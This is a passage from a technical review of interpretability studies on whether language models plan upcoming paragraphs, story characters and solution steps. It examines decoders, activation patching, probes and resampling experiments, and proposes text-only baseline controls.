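Pochinkov and colleagues used the same design to look for a plan of the entire answer. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model condense each answer into a numbered outline of at most five short points, each with up to two subpoints, and encoded the outline with SONAR. They trained a linear map of the same kind to predict the resulting vector from the activations at the newline after the request, before Llama had written any of the answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the decoded outlines against the originals. For comparison, it also graded outlines that Gemma 3 27B wrote from the full answer.

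The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, and at least slightly in 61 per cent. Only 24 per cent shared even minimal detail, which the outline rubric defines as very limited overlap, such as a single shared concept. The corresponding figure for single paragraphs was 57 per cent. (The paper's section on outlines gives it as 52, which is the Continuation ParaScope's score.)

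The printed examples are weaker than one might expect from the numbers. For an answer about student loans, the original outline covers rising college costs, then types of loan, then the consequences of debt. The decoded outline lists expenditure for the first, second and third grades of school and then repeats "Increased Expenditure" many times. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, became one about small dinosaurs. The best example, on waterfowl along the Pacific coast, keeps the birds and mentions habitats and conservation but loses the original's division into regions. In each case the decoder recovered an approximate version of the title but little of the sequence of sections.

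The paper offers two explanations. Llama may not plan at this scale and may instead work out each section only when it reaches it. Or it may hold an outline in a form that a linear map at one token cannot recover. Pochinkov and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, based on their scans for where information about the next paragraph appears.

However, the decoder also missed the subject of the answer altogether in 39 per cent of cases, even though the request states the title and topics in plain words and Llama certainly has access to them. Its failure to find the order of sections is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one. The subject may be spread over the tokens of the request, where later tokens can attend to it, and only weakly represented at the newline. An outline could be stored in the same way.

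SONAR may also cause part of the loss, since it was built to encode sentences for translation rather than lists of five points with subpoints. Gemma's outlines test whether two models summarise an answer alike, but they don't pass through SONAR, so they can't be used to measure how much it loses. It is also unclear whether a nonlinear map would help. For paragraphs, a network with hidden layers of 8,192 units did no appreciably better than the linear map, but the paper reports no such comparison for outlines.

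A more basic unknown is how much of the outline is fixed when the answer begins. Two answers to the same request, even at a temperature of 0.3, may divide the subject into different sections. If they usually do, even the best possible decoder would score low. The researchers could measure this by generating a second answer to each request and grading its outline against the outline of the first. Without this equivalent of the regeneration baseline, it is hard to judge how close a score of 24 per cent is to the highest score a decoder could be expected to reach.

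### How much the preceding text predicts

The most serious challenge to the ParaScopes scores is that the decoders may be recovering a summary of the prompt rather than a plan for the next paragraph. The decoders beat a baseline given an empty prompt and match one given a few tokens of the true paragraph, but neither baseline is given the request or the earlier paragraphs. A fairer baseline would be given all the text up to the boundary and none of Llama's activations. Even a very crude version that simply copied the previous paragraph would probably land on a related subject most of the time in articles like these.

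An informal experiment with the same Llama model gives some idea of what a better text-only predictor can do. It used a million requests, each with up to 19 paragraphs of Llama's answer, generated at a temperature of 0. SONAR encoded each request and paragraph as a vector. A network then learned to predict the answer's paragraphs. It was based on Meta's Large Concept Model, which predicts the SONAR vector of the next passage from those of earlier passages.

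The network predicted the first paragraph's vector from the request alone with a cosine similarity of 0.78, and averaged 0.53 across all the paragraphs of the answer. The first paragraph is often just the title, which the request states. The average is more informative because it includes paragraphs far into the answer. It hardly depended on the network's size. The best version scored 0.54 and one 48 times smaller scored 0.53, which suggests that the predictable part of these answers is not difficult to predict.

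This 0.53 can't be compared directly with the Autoencoder ParaScope's 0.55 because the two scores are on different scales. The first comes from comparing SONAR vectors directly, and the second from comparing decoded text with the original in another model's embedding space, where unrelated paragraphs already score 0.20. The tasks also differ, since the text-only network had to predict many paragraphs ahead and the ParaScope only one. Still, the experiment shows that a predictor with no access to Llama's activations can recover much of the same target.

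A direct test would fit two maps to the same SONAR vectors, one from the activations and one from an embedding of the text so far, and compare them on the same held-out answers. Nobody appears to have done this for paragraphs, but Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for story events in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2) write 500 stories each, with a prompt that asked only for a long story. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, a linear probe on the activations predicted the labels of later events. A second set of probes made the same predictions from embeddings of the same stretch of text.

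For the next event, the activation probes had a mean average precision between 0.643 and 0.754, depending on the model. Average precision measures how well a probe ranks the cases that have a label above those that don't. These scores were 0.190 to 0.282 higher than those of a constant guess. But the better of the two main text-only predictors scored just 0.041 to 0.090 lower than the probes, so the text alone was enough to get 57 to 81 per cent of the probes' improvement over the constant guess.

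Jung and colleagues found a clear advantage for activations over text-only predictors only when predicting the next event. For later events, the activations never significantly outperformed both text-only predictors, although in every model they beat a constant guess for at least four events ahead. Without the text comparison, the results would have seemed to show that the models prepare several events in advance.

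Even there, the activations may simply summarize the story better than a general-purpose embedding does. In three of the four models, an embedding of only the recent context did better than either main text predictor, though still not as well as the activations. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how one represents the text.

If the same pattern holds for Llama's articles, a text-only predictor would match most of the Autoencoder ParaScope's success on subjects, though the ParaScope might keep some smaller advantage for the next paragraph. The text-only predictor could do even better on the articles than on the stories, because the article requests list the topics, while the story request gave no hint of the plot.

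A similar problem affects newer decoders that describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce free-form descriptions of activations. Both papers focus on tasks such as exposing a model's hidden objectives, and neither gives a comparable score for upcoming paragraphs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such a decoder could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, so a test on upcoming paragraphs would need the same text-only comparison.

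## When and where the next topic appears

The decoders described so far each read a single position, either the newline after the request or the double newline before a paragraph. We can't tell from their scores whether information about the next paragraph first appears there or was already present a sentence earlier. To find out, Pochinkov and colleagues moved a decoder along the text token by token in *ParaScopes*, and in a separate experiment mixed the layers of two runs. Both experiments used Gemma 2 9B and texts that switch abruptly from one topic to another. The second topic became readable at the double newline and was hardly readable before it. They conclude that the model forms its plan just in time. The results fit at least as well with the model having access to the topic in the request all along and retrieving it when the new paragraph began.

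### A scan across the boundary

The token scan applies the Continuation ParaScope to each token near the boundary, in five steps.

1. Gemma writes two paragraphs on a chosen pair of topics.
2. The researchers save the residual stream at every token from ten places before the double newline to ten places after it.
3. They patch each of these tokens, one at a time, into the empty prompt.
4. They sample 64 continuations for each token.
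5. They compare the continuations with the original first and second paragraphs, using the cosine similarity of text embeddings.

In the worked example, the first paragraph is about blockchain and the second is about ancient Mayan architecture. The table gives the ranges for that example and the averages over 20 pairs of topics.

| | Tokens before | Double newline | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
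| Example: similarity to the blockchain paragraph | 0.45–0.55 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Example: similarity to the Mayan paragraph | 0.05–0.15 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.70–0.80 |
| 20 pairs: similarity to the second paragraph | 0.12 (±0.08) | 0.48 (±0.15) | 0.65 (±0.12) |

Pochinkov and colleagues call this moderate evidence that Gemma 2 9B is fairly myopic and mostly represents the paragraph it is currently writing.

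The score of 0.65 after the boundary is weak evidence that the model encodes the topic in advance. A token six places into the second paragraph may follow words like "The ancient Mayans built", so its activations can reflect a topic the text has already introduced. The relevant comparison is between the newline and the tokens before it.

It is also unclear whether a similarity of 0.12 means those earlier tokens held nothing about the second topic. In the 2024 study, text from an unpatched empty prompt had an average similarity of only about 0.03 to the original paragraphs. The extra 0.09 could come from a faint trace of the second topic, or from what any two explanatory paragraphs by Gemma have in common. The similarity between the first and second paragraphs of each pair would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

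### What the decoder can miss in mid-sentence

Suppose the patched token is "secure" in the sentence "Blockchain keeps a secure record of transactions." The patch carries over the model's prediction that "record" comes next, so the model will probably finish the sentence and may add another about blockchain. To reach Mayan architecture, it would have to end the paragraph and start a new one, with only the patched token to supply the topic. Even if it did, the score might stay low, because the sample would begin with words about blockchain and text embeddings give too much weight to openings.

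A low score in mid-sentence therefore mainly reflects what the model was about to write, and is much weaker evidence about what else the token encoded. The researchers could have added a double newline straight after the patched token to make the model begin a new paragraph. If the token already encoded the next topic, that topic might then have appeared in the output.

This problem is much smaller at the full stop that ends the first paragraph, because no sentence is left to finish and the likely next token is the double newline. If the full stop held the second topic in a usable form, the patched run should produce a double newline and then write about that topic. In the blockchain example, the range of 0.05 to 0.15 apparently includes the full stop, which would mean that it held little usable information about Mayan architecture. The other pairs are harder to judge because an average can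 hide a higher score at the full stop. If nine of the ten earlier tokens scored 0.10 and the full stop scored 0.30, the average would still be 0.12.

Even if the full stop held no information about the second topic, the model could still attend to that topic in the request. Copying "Mayan architecture" into each token of a paragraph about blockchain would help Gemma little, since it can retrieve the topic from the request when it starts the next paragraph. A model that worked this way would produce the pattern in the table, with almost no information about the second topic before the newline and a jump at the newline.

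"Just in time" could therefore describe when the model selects a topic or when it retrieves one the user has already chosen. The scan doesn't distinguish between these, and its prompts leave very little choice of topic. The model might still select the angle at the newline, such as whether to start with pyramids or city planning, but similarity to the whole paragraph is too coarse a measure to show that.

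### Newlines in the wrong place

In an appendix, Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether the double newline itself makes the next topic appear. They repeated the scan, but replaced one token at a time with a double newline and saved the activations at that position. In the blockchain paragraph, for example, "Blockchain keeps a" might be followed by a double newline instead of "secure". They patched the activations of each inserted newline into the empty prompt and compared the output with the original second paragraph.

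The similarity was highest, at 0.62 (±0.14), when the newline was in its original place. It was 0.45 (±0.12) for a newline five tokens earlier and 0.31 (±0.13) for one five tokens later.

The ordinary tokens before the boundary had averaged 0.12, so a newline placed five tokens early matches the second paragraph far better than the word it replaces. The preceding text is the same in both cases, so the information needed to start the second topic was available to the model before the first paragraph ended. This counts against the idea that the model had to finish one paragraph before it could prepare the next.

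It is unclear how much of the increase comes from retrieval, because a newline also makes the decoder work better by letting it start a new paragraph immediately. The replaced word may have encoded some of the topic too, but the decoder had to finish the sentence before the topic could appear. Adding a newline after the patched word in the empty prompt would separate the two effects. That newline could not attend to the request, so a low score would mean that the misplaced newline had retrieved the topic from its original context.

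The match to the second paragraph drops after the boundary. A newline five tokens into that paragraph matches it less well than a newline five tokens before the boundary, even though the later one directly follows several words about the second topic. If the activations mainly summarised the latest text, the later newline should match better. It may match worse because the request asks for only two paragraphs, so another break suggests that the answer is over or is moving on to something else. The newline's activations seem to depend on what is due next, and not just on the words before it.

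Pochinkov and colleagues cautiously conclude that the newline can cause the model to form a plan in certain cases but doesn't generally do so. They report high variation between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

The two experiments also give different values for the original boundary, 0.48 in the token scan and 0.62 in the appendix test. These should match, because replacing a double newline with a double newline changes nothing, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 20 independent pairs, the gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely cause and the texts or the scoring probably differed.

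The 2024 study used the same model and the same patch and found a third value, a similarity of 0.79 (an average distance of 0.214). If the scan's prompts had a rule against naming the topics, that could explain why the scan scored lower, since the first few tokens would reveal less about the topic. None of these numbers is a stable measure of how much information a newline holds. The values 0.12 and 0.45 also come from different experiments, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain, although at 0.33 it is more than twice the unexplained gap of 0.14.

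### Splicing the layers of two runs

Pochinkov and colleagues scanned Gemma's 42 layers to find which ones carry the next topic, using two requests that differ only in the second topic. Both requests were for 50 words on cleaning a house, followed by 50 words on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. In both runs, the double newline comes after a paragraph about cleaning.

The researchers saved the newline's residual stream from both runs and built hybrids of the two. If $r_A^k$ is the vector at layer $k$ in the kidney run and $r_B^k$ the one in the truck run, the hybrid with its switch at layer $K$ is

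$$\tilde r^k = \begin{cases} r_A^k & \text{if } k \le K \\ r_B^k & \text{if } k > K \end{cases}$$

They patched each hybrid into the empty prompt and compared the output with both original paragraphs, then repeated this with the two runs swapped. The patch comes entirely from the truck run when $K$ is 0 and entirely from the kidney run when $K$ is 42. Somewhere in between, the output should change from trucks to kidneys, and the layers where it changes are the ones that matter for the topic.

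Layers up to about 25 changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 changed it the most, by between 0.15 and 0.25. The last layer added a separate jump of about 0.1, which the researchers attribute to its direct influence on the first output token. They conclude that layers between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the model hold the most information relevant to planning.

Because the patch covers every layer, the newline can affect the new text only through the last layer, which sets the probabilities for the first token, and through later tokens that attend to it. The splice therefore shows at which layers later tokens read the topic from the newline, but not at which layer the topic was written there. For example, an attention sublayer could have written "monster trucks" into the newline's residual stream at layer 15, and later tokens could have read it at layer 30.

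The effect of 0.15 to 0.25 can't be the change per layer, because ten such steps would add up to at least 1.5, far more than the difference between an unrelated text and an identical one. If it is the total for the middle layers, the last layer's jump of 0.1 is 40 to 67 per cent as large. So a good part of what the patch transfers is the choice of the first token.

The middle layers may also encode little more than the next few tokens. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-J's middle layers were best for predicting the token after next, so Gemma's last layer might supply "Monster" while its middle layers supply "trucks". The splice can't distinguish this from a broader representation of the paragraph, because it measures only how close the whole text is to one of the two originals.

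All of this evidence comes from one pair of topics, kidney disease and monster trucks. They differ in tone and field as well as in subject, so the middle layers might have transferred only the fact that the text was medical. More samples make the result for this pair more precise, but they can't show that other topics depend on the same layers. The paper mentions 100 samples for each hybrid and then 64, of which it counts only the best match to each original. A hybrid that produces kidney text once in 64 tries can therefore score as well as one that always does, so the score measures whether a hybrid can produce the topic at all rather than how often it does.

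The trained decoder for Llama 3.2 3B offers some indirect support from many more topics. An earlier version worked about as well without the first half of the layers as with all of them. This fits the idea that later layers are enough, though earlier layers could hold the same information. If attention fetches the topic, the decoder might also rely more on the attention sublayers than on the MLPs. Pochinkov and colleagues found slightly larger weights for attention, with an average norm of 3.56 per layer against 3.39 for the MLPs, but the variation between layers (about 0.4) is more than twice that difference.

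### Punctuation as a store of earlier text

Boundary tokens are also known to carry information about the text before them. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama 3 8B Instruct attends heavily to separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks, often more than to nouns and verbs. They suspected that a separator holds a compressed version of the segment it closes. To test this, they restricted which earlier tokens the model could attend to, without retraining it, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge).

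| Earlier tokens available to attention | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| First 3, nearest 256 and all separators | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| First 3 and nearest 256 | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| First 3 and nearest 380 | 70.9% | 63.4% |

With the separators available, the model stayed close to its full accuracy using less than half of the stored vectors that attention normally uses. Extending the window to 380 tokens instead kept about as many vectors on GSM8K and more on MMLU, but accuracy was lower. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals also worked worse than keeping the separators, so it seems to matter that separators fall at the ends of segments. However, the nearest 256 tokens probably include most of a short problem and its working, so the GSM8K result may mainly show that separators preserve what the model needs from the worked examples before the problem.

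Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured the stored text more directly. They combined one token's activations from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Their score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before token $i$. A lower score means that the token's activations reveal more about the text before it. On fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns were among the highest, in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Since determiners don't end anything, this ability is not special to boundaries. Like any strong trained decoder, the copy may also fill in likely text that the activations don't contain.

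The ParaScopes scores on ordinary articles may reflect a summary of the prompt. Based on the separator studies, Llama may form such a summary by compressing each segment into the token that ends it.

Texts that change topic help show whether a newline encodes a summary of the previous segment or a plan for the next one. In a text that moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the decoder's output from the newline was closer to Mayan architecture, so the newline did more than summarise the segment before it.

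Any summary of the request held in the newline must favour the topic due next rather than just list the topics. The request names both topics, but the decoder recovers mainly the first before the boundary and mainly the second at it. A request for three paragraphs on three topics would test whether the newline also encodes later topics. If a probe at the first boundary recovered the third topic as easily as the second, the newline would hold something like the whole list with the current place marked. If it recovered only the second, the information would be specific to the next paragraph.

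Causal tests may not settle the matter either, because later text can depend on a summary as much as on a plan. Chen and colleagues lowered accuracy by removing distant separators, which they describe as holding a record of earlier text. This is one reason to require backward planning as well, as Hanna and Ameisen do. The kidney and truck requests would allow a simple check for backward planning. If a classifier could predict the second topic from the cleaning paragraph alone, Gemma would have been using that topic while it wrote about the first. Otherwise, Gemma might still have represented the second topic early, but without any visible effect on the first paragraph.

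## Predicting story characters and the number of steps from the prompt

When a request names the next topic, as in the experiments with Gemma, a decoder can succeed by finding a trace of the request. Probes are more informative when they target something the request leaves to the model, such as which animal will enter a story or how many steps a solution will have. Dong and colleagues predicted both from the prompt representation with better-than-chance accuracy, but they did not compare their probes with a predictor that uses only the prompt's text. Experiments that sample many continuations from the same point also suggest that a model can start writing with such choices still open.

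### From a prompt to a label

An attribute rule $g$ gives each greedy answer $y$ a label, such as "squirrel" or "four steps". If $H_x^l$ is the prompt representation of $x$ at layer $l$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the probe $h_\theta$ so that

$$h_\theta(H_x^l) \approx g(y)$$

Dong and colleagues used small neural networks with one hidden layer as probes. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, each in a base version and a chat version. The opening sentences for the stories came from TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K and from a set the paper calls MATH. (The paper links to DeepMind's mathematics dataset, not to the competition problems usually known by that name.)

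They split each dataset 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. They tried 11 hidden-layer sizes, from 1 unit to 1,024, at every layer of the model, which gives 352 combinations for a 32-layer model. They reported the test score of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether they chose that combination by validation score, as the split suggests, or by test score, which would inflate the results.

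### The story task with one example

One prompt gives the model the opening sentence "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and asks it to continue "with one sentence that introduces a new animal character". The model's sentence describes Dependable cruising down the highway and then introduces a chatty parrot.

1. They save the activations of the last prompt token at every layer.
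2. The model writes its sentence by greedy decoding.
3. They search the sentence for an animal, and discard it if it has none, has more than one, or names the animal in the first two words.
4. They keep only the four animals that this model uses most often.
5. They balance the data so that the four are equally common, and train the probe to pick the right one.

A random guess is therefore right 25 per cent of the time. The parrot stays in the data only if parrots are among the four animals this model uses most often, so the task is easier than predicting the animal from all those the model might use.

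The rule about the first two words also allows some very short lookahead. In a sentence like "Suddenly, a squirrel ran past", the animal is the third word and probably the fourth token, which is about as far ahead as Pal and colleagues tested with single tokens in *Future Lens*. Plotting the probe's accuracy against the animal's position in the sentence would show how much of the score comes from cases like this.

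For the number of steps, Dong and colleagues prompted the model for a step-by-step solution starting with "Step 1:", counted the step markers, and left out answers with more than eight. In one example, Randy has 60 mango trees and five less than half as many coconut trees, and the model must find the total. The arithmetic takes three operations (60 ÷ 2 = 30, 30 − 5 = 25, 60 + 25 = 85), but the model's first step only restates the given information. The label therefore depends on both the problem and how the model divides up its work.

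### Results for the two attributes

Dong and colleagues present their scores as charts and describe them in general terms. They also ran some further tests on only one of the two attributes.

| | Animal in the story | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | Above chance | Strong correlation with the true number |
| Base models | Above chance | Weaker but positive correlation |
| Probe trained on one dataset, tested on the other | Still above chance | Still correlated, but less accurate |
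| Hidden units at which scores level off | About 32 | About 16 |
| Layers with the best scores | Late | Middle |
| Larger models in the same family | Better scores | Not tested |
| Accuracy during the writing of the answer | High, then lower, then high | Not tested |

They suggest that models learn to prepare content such as characters in pretraining, while structure such as the number of steps also needs fine-tuning. But the base models were given worked examples instead of an instruction, so the comparison changes both the prompt and the fine-tuning. The story examples introduced an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel, which may also have affected which animals the base models chose.

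Scores rose over the layers, but this does not show whether the last token of the prompt encodes a plan for the story or a summary of the opening sentence. Dong and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model computes a plan, because simple correlations with the prompt would already be present in the input. However, the last token of a chat prompt belongs to the template and is the same for every prompt, so before the first layer it holds nothing that could distinguish one story from another. Information about the opening sentence can reach it only through attention, so the scores would rise in either case.

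The small probes are more reassuring because a network with 16 or 32 hidden units can't compute much by itself. But Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a probe with 32 hidden units has about 131,000 weights, enough to learn many associations between settings and animals.

To study the effect of model size, the researchers compared ten chat models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the animal was easier to predict for larger models, but this pattern did not hold reliably across families. Larger models also have longer activation vectors and more layers to search, and each probe chose among four animals specific to its model. Larger models may also pick the most fitting animal more consistently, which would make their choices easier to predict from the text as well.

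### Partly written answers in the data

Some of the data comes from partly written answers, which complicates the claim about prompt representations. An appendix to the paper explains that, to get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut answers off at random points before the key information appeared and added the activations at those points to the dataset. They kept all versions of an answer in the same part of the split, so the probe could not train on one version and be tested on another.

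This matters most for the number of steps, because the label at such a point is the number of steps remaining. If the answer has reached "Step 5:" and no answer in the data has more than eight steps, at most three remain. A probe could therefore get a good correlation just by detecting how far the answer has progressed.

Models encode which step of a solution they have reached. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes probes that recognise the current step in GSM8K solutions. The researchers trained the probes on solutions with explicit step markers and tested them on solutions in freer formats. On one group of the freer-format solutions, the probes were at least 84% accurate for every step at the best layer.

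Testing only on complete prompts would remove the problem. For partly written answers, a suitable comparison is a countdown that subtracts the steps already written from a typical total. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses a similar countdown for tokens, comparing it and a constant guess of the median with a linear probe that predicts how many tokens remain in an answer.

There is also causal evidence about a related quantity, the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before its answer. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which mainly covers Qwen models, shows that a linear probe can predict this number from the model's activations on the question. The researchers also found a direction in the activations and changed the number by adjusting that direction's magnitude. They suggest that the adjustment works by changing the probability of the marker that ends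 the reasoning. A model could represent how soon to stop in this way without having worked out any particular steps.

### What the prompt's text already predicts

A story's opening sentence can suggest which animal will appear, such as a duck or a frog if the story starts beside a pond, or a squirrel if it starts in the woods. Similarly, harder problems tend to need more steps. In both cases, the probe could succeed because the model's activations summarize the prompt.

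The transfer tests don't rule this out, because ponds suggest ducks in both collections of stories and hard problems need more steps in both sets of math problems. The results for steps even fit this explanation quite well. On the unfamiliar dataset, the predictions still correlated with the true step counts but were less accurate, as we would expect if the probe ranks problems by difficulty but has no information about how finely the model will divide its solutions.

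The missing control is a classifier that uses only the text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) includes two of these in a similar setting, where probes use the activations before an answer to predict whether the model will get it right. One classifier uses word frequencies, and the other uses only the number of words in the prompt. Even the word-count classifier would be worth trying on the number of steps, since a longer word problem usually contains more quantities.

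A stricter control would give Llama and Mistral the same opening sentences and train a separate probe on each model's activations to predict the animal that Llama chooses. If the two probes did equally well, they would be detecting what the opening sentence suggests to any competent reader. If the probe on Llama's activations did better, that would be stronger evidence of something specific to Llama's choice.

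To test predictions of the number of steps, the researchers could compare problems that need the same arithmetic. Some solutions use an extra step to write down the given information, as in the mango example. If a probe could tell which solutions would do this, difficulty would not explain its success. The wording of the problem still might, so this test also needs the text-only comparison.

Whatever these controls found, the information might play no part in the choice, as Hanna and Ameisen's patching test suggests.

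### One greedy answer per prompt

Greedy decoding gives each prompt a single label, even if sampling would often produce a different one. Suppose that after some opening sentence, 35 per cent of sampled continuations introduce a rabbit, 33 per cent a squirrel, and the rest some other animal. If the greedy continuation has a rabbit, the label is "rabbit", and a probe that predicts "rabbit" is scored as correct. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the animal is fixed.

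The animal that greedy decoding produces isn't necessarily the most likely one, because a slightly more probable first word may lead to an animal that few sampled continuations contain.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss some of what happens under sampling. They suggest averaging the attribute over several sampled answers, or training a probe to predict the whole distribution of labels, but leave both for later work. For the story task, sampling 100 continuations from the end of each prompt would take little compute. It would show how often the model chooses the same animal, and whether the probe succeeds mainly on prompts where it does.

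### Resampling from inside an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how open an outcome remains at each token of a text. They started from a greedy answer by GPT-3.5. At each position they listed up to ten tokens that had at least a 5 per cent chance of coming next, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the outcome of every continuation, such as the final answer to a problem. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of outcomes when token $w$ comes at position $t$, the overall distribution at that position is

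$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

where $p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})$ is the model's probability for $w$ given the text so far. A statistical model then looked for abrupt changes in $o_t$ along the answer. Because each answer required about a million tokens of sampling, they analysed only about 30 examples for each of seven tasks.

Some of the changes came at trivial tokens. In one GSM8K problem, the correct answer, 21, was the most likely final answer at the start. At a later point, the most likely answer became 3,528 dollars if the model opened a bracket and 504 dollars if it wrote "by". Of the GSM8K solutions, 27 per cent had at least one abrupt change in the final answer. Bigelow and colleagues did not track the number of steps, which could stay the same while the answer changes.

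Stories were much steadier, with an abrupt change in only 7 per cent, or about two in 30. This may reflect the prompt, which supplied two endings from a dataset called StoryCloze and told the model to finish with one of them. In that dataset, one ending fits the story and the other doesn't, so a model could favour the fitting one throughout without having prepared any plot. A story with no set endings would be a much better test of whether the model settles the ending from the start.

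Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model could generate the whole text without sampling a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. This averaged only 0.27 for the stories and 0.18 for GSM8K, which suggests that outcomes stay quite open. These values need some caution because the paper's formula would make this chance rise with text length, although the paper describes it as falling. The method also samples continuations according to the model's probabilities and then weights them by those probabilities again, so a single likely continuation can outweigh the other 29. This may make outcomes look more changeable than they are.

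In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained the kind of probe that Dong and colleagues had left for future work. They sampled continuations from the tokens of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to ten multiple-choice mathematics questions, then trained a linear probe to predict the distribution of final answers from the model's activations at each token. As a control, they trained a second probe on Gemma 2 2B's activations for the same text.

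The predictions were scored by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85, the probe on Gemma's activations 0.19 and the probe on Llama's own 0.11. Gemma's activations for the same text therefore gave 89 per cent of the improvement over the baseline that Llama's gave. The remaining gap could reflect something specific to Llama's choice, or Llama's activations may represent the text better because Llama is the larger model. Both probes were tested on held-out tokens, apparently from the same answers they had trained on. Neighbouring tokens have similar distributions, so the scores are probably better than they would be on new questions.

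The same researchers tried to steer Llama towards a chosen answer at different tokens in four examples. Steering worked better where the chosen answer was still likely without it, with a correlation of 0.57. In their main example, once the model chose the word "loss", one answer was almost certain and steering towards another hardly ever worked. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models are often uncertain at first and converge on one behaviour as they reason.

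### Lower accuracy in the middle of the sentence

Dong and colleagues also applied their animal probe at equal intervals between the first token of the continuation and the token before the animal. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as three phases, in which the model starts with an overview, then focuses on the next few words, and finally settles the details.

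The rise at the end may not involve any planning, because the text itself narrows the choice. After "a chatty", a parrot is much more likely than a rabbit.

The fall in the probe's accuracy in the middle of the sentence has several possible causes. The choice of animal may become less certain. The middle tokens may hold less information about the animal because later tokens can still get it from the prompt. Or they may hold it in a form that the probe was not trained to read. Training a new probe for each position would test this last explanation. Resampling continuations from the middle of the sentence would test whether the choice becomes less certain. If nearly all of them still introduced a parrot, the choice would be as settled as before, even if the probe did badly there.

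*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy when probes predicted whether a model would call an external tool. Before any reasoning, the probes detected the decision with over 90 per cent accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark, but their accuracy fell significantly while the model reasoned. Here too, the drop alone doesn't show that the decision became less certain.

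### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model can appear to have made a choice when it hasn't. In their example, a user asks a chat model to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The model, they argue, only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, so at any point it could still name any of a set of objects.

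They test this by giving up, asking for the object, and then regenerating the model's reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. They present this as an expected result and give no counts. They add that the model could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in a hidden monologue or in code.

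Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model chose a secret word for Hangman, or played a patient with a secret illness. After some turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the secret it had revealed and reject all the other candidates. Standard chat models failed regardless of size. Letting the models keep private notes between turns restored consistency.

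They also prove that such failures are unavoidable without private memory. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "kettle" and "teapot", and the user asks whether the object plugs in. The right answer is yes if the model has a kettle in mind and no if it has a teapot. But the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so the reply can't be guaranteed to be right in both.

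The proof assumes that either object could have been the secret after the same conversation. It doesn't cover a model that always chooses "kettle" after a given opening, since that model could work out the same secret again at every turn. A model could choose an animal at the end of a story prompt in the same way, by computing the same strong preference each time it processes the text. The proof is therefore compatible with Dong and colleagues' claim, and only sampling can show how strong the preference is. Its strength probably varies a lot between prompts, since "Think of an object" barely narrows the choice, whereas an opening sentence about a pond favours a few animals.

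### Beyond one sentence

An animal that appears in a single continuation sentence may have no effect on what happens later. Jung and colleagues studied whole stories, and their design also separates the influence of the prompt from that of sampling. Each model wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, so the prompt representation was identical for all of them and no probe could be used on it to predict how the stories would differ. Those differences came from random sampling during writing, whereas the differences in the animal study came entirely from the prompts.

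Jung and colleagues also tested whether they could use a probe's direction to change the story. They added the direction their probe used to predict a change in a relationship to the activations of OLMo 3.1 32B, at the last prompt token and every later token. They generated 100 stories for each condition.

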